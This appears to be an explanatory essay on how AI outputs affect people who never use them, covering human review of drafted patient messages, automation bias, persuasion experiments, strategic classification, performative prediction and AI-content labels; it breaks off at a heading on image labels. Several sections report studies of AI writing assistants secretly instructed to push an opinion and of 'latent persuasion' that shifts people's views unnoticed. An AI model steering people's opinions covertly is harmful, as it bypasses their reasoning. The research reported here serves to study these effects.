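# How AI outputs influence people who do not use them, and whether human review protects them

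## People affected by AI systems they do not use

AI systems influence many people who never use them. Software ranks job applications, and a recruiter reads them from the top. A language model writes part of a newspaper article. A search engine's AI summary attributes a crime to an innocent man. The applicants, the readers and the man did not use the software, and some of them will never learn that it was involved. Organisations that use AI often say that a person checks the output before it can do harm. How well this protects people depends on how the output reaches them and when the check happens.

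Suppose a woman who takes a tablet for high blood pressure writes to her doctor through the hospital's online portal because she feels dizzy when she stands up. An AI tool in the doctor's inbox drafts a reply that tells her to halve the dose. The doctor reads the draft between appointments, adds a friendly line and sends it. That evening the woman cuts her tablet in two. She did not use the AI tool herself, and she could not tell from the message that AI was involved.

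The woman is invented, but doctors at WashU, the university in St Louis, use a real version of the tool, made by the medical-records company Epic. WashU says the software reads the incoming message and the relevant parts of the medical record, then writes a draft. The doctor can edit the draft or ignore it and write a new reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which covers 23 studies, gives the same general description of such tools. Hospitals want the help because patients write more than they used to. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, reports that messages rose from 0.99 to 2.50 per active patient per year between 2020 and 2025. Epic says more than 85% of its customers use its AI, though that figure covers all its AI features, not just drafted replies.

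Clinicians used only 12% to about 36% of drafts in the early live trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed. Most of these trials were from 2024 and ran on GPT-4, which is now an old model. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* adds that clinicians needed to edit nearly everything before sending it. However, editing a draft is not the same as checking it, and the doctor in the example also edited the draft.

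### Who does what

The *developer* builds the system. The developers here are the company that trained the language model and Epic, which built the inbox tool around it. The European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act. The Act's term for a body that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name is "provider". The *deployer* is the organisation or professional that uses the system under its own authority, in this case the hospital. The Act exempts anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity.

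The doctor is both the *user*, the person who operates the system or asks for its output and receives it directly, and the *reviewer*, the person who examines the output and can change or stop it. Different people could hold these roles. Combining them has a drawback, because the draft is meant to save the doctor time in the evening and checking it takes up some of that time.

The patient is a *non-user*, someone whose beliefs, choices or options change because of the output of an AI system they have not operated. Her own message was the input, so in a sense she started the tool. But her question was for a doctor, and she neither chose the software nor asked for its output.

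An AI system's output differs from the decision a person makes with it and from the outcome of that decision. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system recommends 30 mg of penicillin (the output), the doctor prescribes 50 mg (the decision), and the patient's pain eases (the outcome). A reviewer can act only between the output and the decision, but the patient lives with the outcome whether or not anyone intervened.

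### Three kinds of non-user

Some non-users are an *audience*, meaning they receive AI-generated content that they did not request. An audience can be a newspaper's readers or one person who receives an AI-written email.

In research on AI-assisted decisions, a *decision subject* is someone about whom another person makes a decision with the help of an AI output. For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven decision subjects, of whom five had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to a service. A decision subject may not receive any AI-written text. For example, a rejected applicant may get a letter written entirely by a human.

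A *bystander* is a person affected by an AI output that is neither addressed to them nor an assessment of them. Examples include the man falsely accused in the search summary and a person whose face someone puts into a fake video.

These are positions rather than types of person, so one person can hold two at once. The woman with the tablet is a decision subject, because her doctor looked at the draft when settling her dose, and an audience of one, because she read the draft's words. A doctor who rejected the draft's wording but kept its dose would have protected her as a reader but not as a patient.

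Most of the 499 publicly reported incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) harmed people who were not interacting with the system "directly and intentionally". The paper also cites an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because faked images and voices are made to reach third parties. But part of the difference may come from method, since Li and colleagues sorted the incidents by hand and the earlier team used language models. Li and colleagues also warn that news reports favour sensational cases such as deepfakes, while people tend to conceal their quiet use of AI at work. The count therefore shows that harm to non-users is common among incidents that reach the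 press, but not how common it is overall.

Other writers have other names for much the same people, and the names do not line up exactly:

- *Indirect stakeholder* comes from value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology, and means anyone whom a system affects without their interacting with it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts patients' families, insurers and hospital administrators among them when a doctor uses a language model.
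- *Secondary stakeholder* comes from business theory, where it means a party whose relationship with a firm is less clear than that of the people it affects directly.
- *Affected individuals* is the term in NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, from the US standards agency. It is the broadest of the set, since it takes in people affected directly or indirectly who "do not necessarily interact" with the system, and so it includes users as well.
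- *Affected person* appears in the AI Act, which does not define it. The right to an explanation on the European Commission's *Article 86* page belongs to an affected person "subject to a decision", so it serves decision subjects and leaves out audiences and bystanders.
- *Data subject* in European data protection law means the person whom personal data are about. Users can be data subjects too. The British defence ministry's guide *Who or what should be considered stakeholders for AI-enabled systems?* gives the term another sense, people whose data trained the system.

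### Cases on the boundary

A broad definition of people affected by AI can include everyone. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) asks whether everyone becomes a stakeholder once AI systems are public-facing. One way to keep the category useful is to count only people whose beliefs, choices or options would have been different without the AI's output. This test does not settle who counts as a user, which is hard to decide in three common situations.

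A person who types a question into a search engine may find an AI summary above the links. The contact is direct, because the person operated the search engine, but it is not intentional, at least not towards the AI. The searcher therefore does not count as a user under the test that Li and colleagues apply, and on that reading is an audience, having received generated text without requesting it. A searcher who types a follow-up question to the summary becomes a user, and so, arguably, does one who now phrases every search with the summary in mind. Whether the searcher is an audience or a user, no reviewer reads the summary first, because the software writes it at the moment of the search.

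A warehouse worker whose shifts come from an AI scheduling system is a decision subject, even if she opens the app every morning, because her employer chose the system and she can't set its schedule aside. This is true even on days when no manager looks at the rota, because the employer decided in advance that it would be binding. The international standards on AI seem consistent with this, as they have a role called "AI subject", which URM Consulting, a compliance consultancy, paraphrases as including workers. If the same app lets her ask for a shift swap and proposes one, she is a user for that request but still a decision subject for the rest of her week.

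The hardest case is advice passed on privately, as when a man asks a chatbot about his back pain and a week later passes the advice on to a friend, who acts on it. If he forwards the text, the friend is plainly an audience. If he retells it in his own words, the friend is still an audience as long as the chatbot's advice survives the retelling, though each further retelling makes it harder to say whose advice it is. If the friend had asked the man to put the question to the chatbot and then read the answer on his phone, the friend would effectively be a user. The law offers little protection here. The man acted privately, so he is not a deployer under the AI Act, and the friend has no deployer to ask for an explanation. The only reviewer is the man, who probably doesn't think of himself as one.

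### Forms of human review

*Human review* means that a person who can change or stop an AI output examines it, either before it takes effect or on appeal afterwards. Much of the legal and policy writing uses the broader term "human oversight". *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, includes work done before a system goes live. Testing a system before launch is valuable, but it is not human review, because nobody has yet seen the output that will reach the person affected.

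When the doctor clicks "send", that is *approval of each output*, and it happens before the output affects the non-user. Some uses require more than one approval. Article 14, as given on the European Commission's page, forbids deployers from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control. This form of review also takes a lot of time, because someone has to read every output. In one trial covering 10,679 replies, included in Hu and colleagues' review, doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying.

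*Monitoring with power to intervene* is a looser form of review, in which a supervisor watches a running system and overrides a result or halts the system when something looks wrong. The intervention may come too late for some people. If a benefits official notices at noon that the software is refusing nearly everyone and stops it, the afternoon's claimants are unaffected, but the morning's claimants have already been refused.

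In an *audit of samples*, reviewers examine a share of past decisions after they have taken effect. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% as an example and recommends including both favourable and unfavourable results. If a system makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong, a random 10% sample will contain two of the errors on average and has a roughly 88% chance of containing at least one. An auditor who recognises errors will therefore probably learn that there is a problem. However, about 18 of the 20 people will still have the wrong decision unless the audit leads someone to look for them.

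An *appeal* also comes after the effect, but the affected person starts it by objecting, and someone must then look again. When online platforms remove posts, for example, software may make the first decision and EU law brings in qualified staff only afterwards, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars. People can appeal only if they know there is something to appeal against. The rejected applicant at least knows about the rejection, but the woman with the tablet has no reason to complain because, as far as she knows, her doctor answered her question.

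Her case also shows why approval matters so much. An audit done after she has halved the dose can improve next month's drafts, but it can't undo what she did that evening.

### Automation bias

The doctor's approval protects the patient only if the doctor actually judges the draft. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, the record may contain a kidney result that makes the new dose unwise, but the doctor overlooks it because the draft is fluent and the system is usually right. The EDPS concludes that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

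High agreement between people and machines does not prove automation bias, however. The EDPS cites Durham Constabulary, an English police force that in 2017 deployed software to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions and frequently followed the score. This could reflect automation bias, but it could equally mean that the officers checked the scores and most were sound. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence of what reviewers do when the output is wrong.

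Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital system in Houston, reports that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about test results when clinicians had started from an AI draft. We can't tell from this figure whether patients understood their results better or whether some felt reassured when they should have asked again. It also doesn't show how much AI outputs change what non-users believe and do, or whether human review protects them when the output is wrong, and a patient's safety depends on both.

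## Four ways an AI output changes a non-user's choice

An AI output *influences* someone if changing or removing it would have changed their beliefs, choices or options. If the doctor would have told the woman with the tablet to halve her dose even without the AI draft, the draft did not influence her dose, although its wording may have changed how worried she felt. If the doctor would otherwise have asked her to come in for a blood test first, the draft changed what she did that evening.

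Comparing an AI output with a different output can give a different answer from comparing it with no output. With a more cautious draft, the patient might have cut a quarter off the tablet. Without the drafting tool, the doctor might not have replied until the next morning, and the patient would have taken the full dose that night. A claim about influence therefore needs to specify the comparison. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) makes this distinction in statistical terms, defining a "deployment effect" as the difference between using a model and not using it, and a "retraining effect" as the difference between one version of the model and the next.

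Asking people whether an AI influenced them is a poor substitute for the comparison. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants made a ranking and could revise it after an AI gave its own. When the AI tailored its advice to the participant's context, reconsideration rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, but participants' opinion of the AI hardly changed. They did report feeling more influenced, so self-reports have some value. However, these participants knew they were dealing with an AI, whereas non-users often don't and so can't report an influence they have no reason to suspect.

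### Influence, harm and manipulation

An AI's influence can help the person it reaches. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, asked 672 people to assess two résumés for a financial analyst job, one from "Jennifer" and one from "John". An AI tool suggested phrases as they wrote. For some participants, the suggestions about Jennifer used stereotypically masculine words, such as "analytical" and "ambitious". For others, the suggestions about her used words such as "supportive", or neutral words. The suggestions about John were always neutral.

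Participants who saw the "analytical" wording rated Jennifer as more competent and offered her a higher salary, though she had not used the tool herself. In the other two groups, she got significantly lower offers than John, but this wording largely closed the gap, according to the University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked*. It also made participants less willing to work with her.

*Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, whether or not it harms them. Suppose the woman had read in the draft that patients who stay on the full dose usually end up in hospital. If this was false but halving the dose was right for her, the message manipulated her but also helped her. A bank that refuses a loan because of an AI score may harm the applicant without manipulating him, because the refusal changes only what he can do, not how he reasons.

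### The four routes

AI outputs affect the choices of non-users by four main routes:

- *Message*: someone reads or hears AI-generated content and changes their mind.
- *Decision*: an official or professional decides with AI advice, and the decision changes the options open to someone else.
- *Intermediary*: someone absorbs a view from an AI and passes it on as their own.
- *Anticipation*: people change their behaviour because they expect an AI to judge them.

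A message affects a non-user only if it changes what they think, while a decision can affect them whatever they think. The woman halved her dose because she believed the reply, and she might have believed it equally if a software agent had contacted her without any doctor. A loan applicant can be certain that he deserves the money and still be refused, so the AI's effect on him depends on how closely the loan officer follows its advice. One output can affect a non-user in both ways, as the doctor's draft did.

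A reviewer can usually find a moment to step in when an AI output influences someone through a message or a decision, but this is much harder when the influence passes through an intermediary or when people act in anticipation.

### Intermediaries who pass on an AI's views

The best-known experiment on intermediaries, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-3, which is now several model generations old. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, and two groups had a writing assistant that offered to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society in one of these groups and bad in the other.

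People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of the effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the effect was smaller but still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the task. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Most participants did not notice the slant, and even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced.

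*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments, with 2,582 people, in which writers' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. The assistant had more influence than the same suggestions shown as static text, and warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. According to Scientific American, attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. So even a writer who properly reviews and rejects every suggestion may still have absorbed the AI's view.

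One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that writers with an assistant on the screen spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more evaluating and developing the ideas in front of them. They can disagree with a suggestion and still write about the subject it raised. Something similar may happen outside writing. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed, and interacting with the AI made their judgements more biased.

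Jakesch and colleagues call the influence they found "latent persuasion" and point out that a language model may lean towards an opinion by accident. It is unclear whether latent persuasion is manipulation. They think the influence was at least partly subconscious, which would count as bypassing people's reasoning, but they could not establish the mechanism. If they are right, a model could manipulate people without anyone intending it.

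All these experiments measured effects on the writer. Jakesch and colleagues did recruit 500 other people to read the posts, but only to label the opinion in each sentence, and they didn't test whether reading changed anyone's mind. Any effect on readers is therefore an inference. It is a reasonable one, since the posts themselves changed, but the effect could be weaker for readers because they have their own views and hear from other people.

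In the main study of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version of each paragraph from the writer's rating, notes or full text, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. On 100-point scales, readers who did not know AI was involved rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident.

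The AI versions also changed what readers thought and did. In a follow-up with 7,996 new readers, they moved readers' own opinions 1.41 points further towards the writer's side than the human versions did. In another follow-up, readers entrusted the writer with an extra 1.56p out of 20p. Both effects were larger where the AI had changed the impression of the writer more. Where it had changed that impression least, the AI versions were not measurably more persuasive.

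Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they did not edit more when the researchers warned them that AI tends to have this effect. Röttger and colleagues conclude that human review is "at best a weak safeguard" against more opinionated political writing. They acknowledge that people with more at stake than paid volunteers might check the text more carefully.

This is good evidence that AI text can influence readers after a person has approved it. The assistants in this study worked from the writers' own opinions, and readers saw the text itself. The study does not show what happens when someone absorbs an opinion from an assistant and repeats it in their own words in conversation a week later, so any influence on the listener in that case is still an inference.

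### People who expect an AI to judge them

A job applicant who hears that software will assess her may change her answers before the software has produced anything. She is responding to the output she expects, so the useful comparison is between expecting an AI judge and expecting a human one. The effect does not require an announcement. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) describes a survey of 1,421 job applicants assessed through games by the company Equalture, which had not told them who or what would judge them. Most suspected an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly were slightly more likely to say they had adapted their behaviour.

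Goergen and colleagues ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college, which would use either an AI or a person to assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, those who expected the AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). They apparently did this because they believed that AI values analysis. In a later study, the researchers asked some participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and these participants then presented themselves much as people did for a human judge.

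The effect also appeared when people had something to gain. In one study, 1,789 applicants to an exclusive research pool ranked eight traits by how well each described them. Those who expected an algorithm to judge the ranking put analytical traits higher. The researchers also advertised a real event-planning job on Upwork, a freelancing site, and received 278 applications. Applicants who expected an AI to assess them placed themselves at 4.41 on a scale from intuitive (1) to analytical (7), against 4.02 for those who expected a human. The Upwork result is weaker evidence because the researchers could not guarantee that the two groups were comparable.

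People also adjust for human judges, but less. In another of the studies, participants describing themselves averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale when they expected no assessment, 5.60 when they expected a human judge, and 5.85 when they expected an AI. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. They chose that threshold themselves, although others gave similar results. Part of the 27% is probably ordinary variation, because people rarely answer a questionnaire exactly the same way twice.

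Expecting an AI judge can change people's work as well as how they describe themselves. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs, with a bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. About half expected ChatGPT to judge the captions, and the rest expected a graduate student. The ChatGPT group wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94). PhD students and an AI both graded this group's captions lower than captions of the same length from the other group.

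They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, judging mainly by how often they pasted text. Their use of these tools does not explain the lower quality, because captions written with such help tended to be better. An employer might still accept somewhat worse captions, because grading them all cost $11.67 with AI and $6,480 with graduate students.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study this kind of behaviour as a game. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) call the players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. Contestant sees the rule and can change some of his features, at a penalty, before Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so he changes his features to gain acceptance only if the penalty is less than 2. Their example is a school that considers the number of books in a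 child's home because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who know this can fill the attic with unread books.

Suppose an employer's software accepts anyone who scores at least 70 on an online test, because people who reach 70 without coaching usually do the job well. Coaching raises the score but teaches nothing useful for the job. The job is worth £2,000 to each applicant. Each extra point from coaching costs most applicants £100, but it would cost Dora £200 because she would have to give up paid evening shifts to attend. When the employer notices that coached applicants are getting in, it raises the cut-off to 90.

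| Applicant | Score without coaching | With a cut-off of 70 | With a cut-off of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 60 | Pays £1,000 and gets in | Would need £3,000, gives up |
| Ben | 45 | Would need £2,500, gives up | Would need £4,500, gives up |
| Chen | 75 | Gets in without paying | Pays £1,500 and gets in |
| Dora | 75 | Gets in without paying | Would need £3,000, gives up |

With the lower cut-off, the employer hires Asha, who is probably not good enough for the job. The higher cut-off keeps her out, but Chen then has to spend £1,500 to prove what the test would have shown for free. Dora is as good as Chen but loses the job because coaching costs her more. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) analyses this kind of inequality and notes that access to test preparation tends to follow income and race.

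People also change their behavior to get past automated systems outside hiring. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) describes activists who reword their posts or turn them into screenshots to get past automated moderation. This takes them time and changes what their followers read.

The game assumes that applicants know the rule and calculate correctly. Goergen and colleagues' participants didn't know the rule and guessed that the AI preferred analytical people. A wrong guess could make someone hide the quality that the employer wanted. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) tries to model people's behavior in the game more realistically. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the employer's rule when costs are simple, like the price per point above, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that finding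 the best possible rule is intractable in general.

### Performative prediction

A prediction can change its own outcome even if nobody tries to game it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a customer a higher interest rate because its model predicts that the customer may default on a loan. The higher rate then makes default more likely. They call such predictions *performative* and treat strategic classification as a special case. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that strategic classification starts from assumptions about what each person wants, while performative prediction assumes only that the population responds fairly smoothly to changes in the predictive model.

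Machine learning normally judges a model by its average error on a fixed population. Here the population depends on the model. Let θ stand for the model's settings, and D(θ) for the mix of customers and outcomes that results when the bank uses those settings. The error on one case, Z, is ℓ(Z; θ). The *performative risk* is the average error when the cases come from D(θ):

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

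The settings appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the cases the bank tests those predictions on. A model is *optimal* if no other settings give a lower performative risk, counting the changes each would cause. It is *stable* if retraining it on the outcomes it has produced gives the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a highly simplified bank. Suppose half the customers look risky and half look safe, and that without any model 70% of the risky-looking group would default. A model trained on past loans predicts 70% for this group. The bank raises the group's interest rate, and now 74% default. The retrained model predicts 74%, so the bank raises the rate again. This continues until the model predicts 75% and 75% default. The model is then stable, because retraining no longer changes it.

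With the same figures, the optimal model predicts a default risk of about 83% for the risky-looking group, and about 77% of them default. That prediction is too high, but the model's average squared error is slightly lower (0.183, against 0.188 for the stable model) because it pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, and outcomes that are closer to certain are easier to predict. The model is optimal by the bank's measure of error but worse for customers who look risky. Customers who look safe gain, since they pay less interest and default less often.

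The two models are close in this example. Perdomo and colleagues prove that they must be close when the error measure is well behaved and the population does not react too strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal without such conditions.

The stable model harms some customers even though its predictions are accurate. An auditor who compares its predictions with the outcomes will find 75% for both. But five in every hundred risky-looking customers default because the bank used the model, and the auditor can discover this only by estimating what would have happened without it. Perdomo and colleagues' framework does not include that comparison, so *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* adds the deployment effect.

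### Effects that come before the output

Chen spends his £1,500 on coaching before the software scores him. A recruiter who later reviews the result will see a score of 90 and find nothing wrong. Even if she finds a mistake, correcting it won't refund the coaching. Dora never takes the test, so there is no output about her to review. Similarly, a manager who regraded the captions by hand would be reviewing text that people had written for ChatGPT to grade.

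An employer can reduce these effects only by acting earlier, through the rule it sets or what it tells people about the process. Goergen and colleagues tested one such measure on 2,370 people, who again ranked traits to describe themselves. Some expected an AI to judge them, some expected a human, and the rest expected an AI to handle the early stages and a human to make the final decision. The researchers added up each person's ranks for the four analytical traits, so a lower total meant that the person had described themselves as more analytical. The median total was 18 among those who expected an AI, 20 among those who expected a human, and 19 among those who expected both.

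Expecting a human to make the final decision therefore reduced the effect but did not remove it. The participants were responding to what the researchers had told them about the process, before anyone had reviewed anything. The same promise would presumably work just as well if no human ever looked at the results, and a careful review that nobody had announced would not change how applicants presented themselves.

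## Readers of AI-generated messages, and whether labels help them

The woman with the tablet read a finished reply and never talked to the AI tool, so it could not answer her doubts or try another argument. To study people in her position, researchers give participants a fixed text, image or video and measure what changes. Many other experiments on AI persuasion have participants talk with a chatbot, which makes them users.

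Talking with an AI model can change people's opinions more than reading a message it wrote. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults either discussed a political issue with an AI model or read a 200-word message that the model had written. Conversation moved opinions 2.94 points further than the message did with GPT-4o (41% more), and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5 (52% more). Using chatbot results to estimate the effect on readers would therefore overstate it, by roughly half in this case, but these figures imply that the message alone still moved opinions by about seven points.

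### How far a message moves its readers

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against people's existing opinions. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to the traits and beliefs they had reported at the start of the survey. Two more groups chatted with the model for six turns, and control groups received no persuasion. Everyone answered the same three questions about the issue before and after.

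Compared with the control groups, participants moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the AI's position. They also became more willing to vote for a candidate who held that position. But people who had read a single message did not become noticeably more respectful of those who disagreed with them.

Tailoring the message made no clear difference, although the experiments were large enough to detect a gap of about two points. The chats did no better than the single messages either, which conflicts with the British result. Argyle and colleagues suggest that longer conversations might work better.

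The weak result on tailoring may be partly because the tailored messages were not very different from the generic ones. When the researchers had a model summarise each message's main argument in a sentence, the summaries of the two kinds overlapped heavily. GPT-4 had apparently changed the presentation more than the argument. Argyle and colleagues accept that tailoring might be more effective if it used information about readers that is harder to obtain.

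Later results on personalisation are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), readers rated personalised donation appeals no more persuasive than generic ones, and AI-written appeals with false personalisation lower than either. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that tailoring can help in counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or toxic posts. If generic messages usually work about as well as personalised ones, an organisation can influence readers without knowing anything about them, so rules on personal data will do little to stop it.

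A message can move people further when they have no settled view. For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) chose four policies that Americans seldom argue about: geoengineering, drug importation, salaries for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. Each of the 1,601 participants read an AI-generated message about one of these policies. On a scale from 0 to 100, their views moved by an average of 9.74 points, as if a typical reader had gone from 50 to about 60.

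The choice of topics probably explains much of the difference between 9.74 points and Argyle and colleagues' 2.5 to 4. Method may also explain some of it. Argyle and colleagues compared their readers with people who had seen no persuasive message, while everyone in the other experiment read one. The 9.74 points may therefore include some change that would have happened anyway when people answered the same question twice.

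Gallegos and colleagues had also corrected the factual errors in the messages by hand before anyone read them. This was a kind of human review, and the messages were still persuasive. A reviewer who checks only the facts may therefore leave most of a message's influence intact.

### AI writers and human writers

Studies that compare AI messages with human-written ones often find little difference in their effects. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI was about as good as humans at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but worse at changing intentions. In one-way communication, such as a newscast, AI had more effect on behaviour than humans did. *I understand your perspective* (2026) summarises a trial in which policy commentaries by people and by language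 models changed readers' support equally. Other researchers have found the same for propaganda.

In some experiments, AI-written messages did better than human-written ones. Readers in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* rated AI-written donation appeals 5.09 for persuasiveness on average, against 4.84 for human-written ones. But these readers were judging how persuasive the appeals seemed, and Gallegos and colleagues note that ratings of political content do not necessarily match its effect on opinions. Röttger and colleagues measured opinions directly and also found that AI versions of people's paragraphs had slightly more effect than the originals.

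If a charity replaces its copywriter with a language model and sends the same number of letters, its readers will probably respond much as before. But if it uses the money it saves to write to ten times as many people, nine-tenths of them would not otherwise have received a letter, so the AI's influence on them is the whole effect of the letter.

### How long the effect lasts

Most of the evidence on how long these effects last comes from conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the effect of talking with an AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

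Argyle et al. and Gallegos et al. measured opinions immediately after people had read the messages. If the effect of a message faded as quickly as that of a conversation, a shift of 9.74 points would shrink to about four after a month and to less than two by the end of the longer period. It might fade faster, because reading a short message may take less effort than defending a position in a chat. According to the Elaboration Likelihood Model, an established theory of persuasion, attitudes last longer when people have put effort into thinking about the arguments.

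### What survey experiments leave out

Participants in these experiments read what the researchers give them. Outside the experiments, people choose what to read, and many who choose a political message already agree with it. A message that would shift sceptics by four points if they read it has no effect on those who scroll past it.

The experiments also lacked competing messages. Argyle and colleagues expect that their effects might shrink in everyday life, where people read political arguments among many distractions. Repeated exposure could make the effects larger, but the researchers don't know, because each participant saw only one message or had one short chat.

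Surveys also tend to measure opinions and intentions rather than behaviour. Argyle and colleagues asked people how they would vote, which they call an imperfect proxy for behaviour. Even a change in behaviour may not last. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested donations. About four and a half months after the conversation, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

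These gaps suggest that surveys overstate the effect of political messages on the public. But surveys could easily understate the effect of the message on the woman with the tablet. She had asked for it, trusted the person who sent it, had no competing advice, and acted on it the same evening. A survey about college athletes' pay is probably a poor guide to how strongly a dose recommendation from her own doctor would affect her.

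### What a label is for

Many policymakers want AI-generated content to carry a label. A label can serve several purposes, which the woman's message helps to separate:

- *Informing her of the origin*: the hospital adds a line stating that AI drafted the reply. She learns how the text was made, but not whether the dose is right.
- *Warning her of falsity*: the hospital adds a line stating that the dose is wrong.
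- *Reducing the influence*: she reads the added line and, because of it, does not halve her dose.

Software can label every output as AI-generated. Warning readers that a message is false is harder because someone has to review the content first. Neither the label nor the warning is certain to reduce the message's influence.

### Labels on written arguments

To test labels, Gallegos and colleagues told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief on the same experiment, gives examples of the messages' titles, including "College athletes should be paid salaries."

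Of the participants who saw a label, 92.0% believed it (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human one). Among participants who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

But the labels had no significant effect on persuasion. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

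The labels may still have had some effect. The first interval is consistent with the AI label reducing persuasion by up to 1.73 points, just under a fifth of the average effect. When the researchers excluded people who did not believe their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points and came close to significance. The gap was clearer among older participants, who moved 3.13 points less with the AI label than with the human one. Gallegos and colleagues consider the comparison with no label the most relevant to policy, since a labelling law would normally leave human-written text unlabelled.

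One likely explanation is that good reasons for a policy, such as paying college athletes, are just as good when the reader learns that an AI wrote them. The label's wording may also have helped, because calling an AI "expert" makes it sound more reliable. Gallegos and colleagues caution that they surveyed Americans in 2024, through an online panel whose members were relatively familiar with AI text.

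Labels have had more effect on health messages. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments made up for part of the loss. *I understand your perspective* cites research in which people often found AI-written messages in favour of vaccination more persuasive than human ones, unless they were labelled as AI-written. In both cases, the label weakened messages meant to improve people's health. Readers may care more about the source of health advice because they find it harder to check the reasoning themselves.

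### Labels on images

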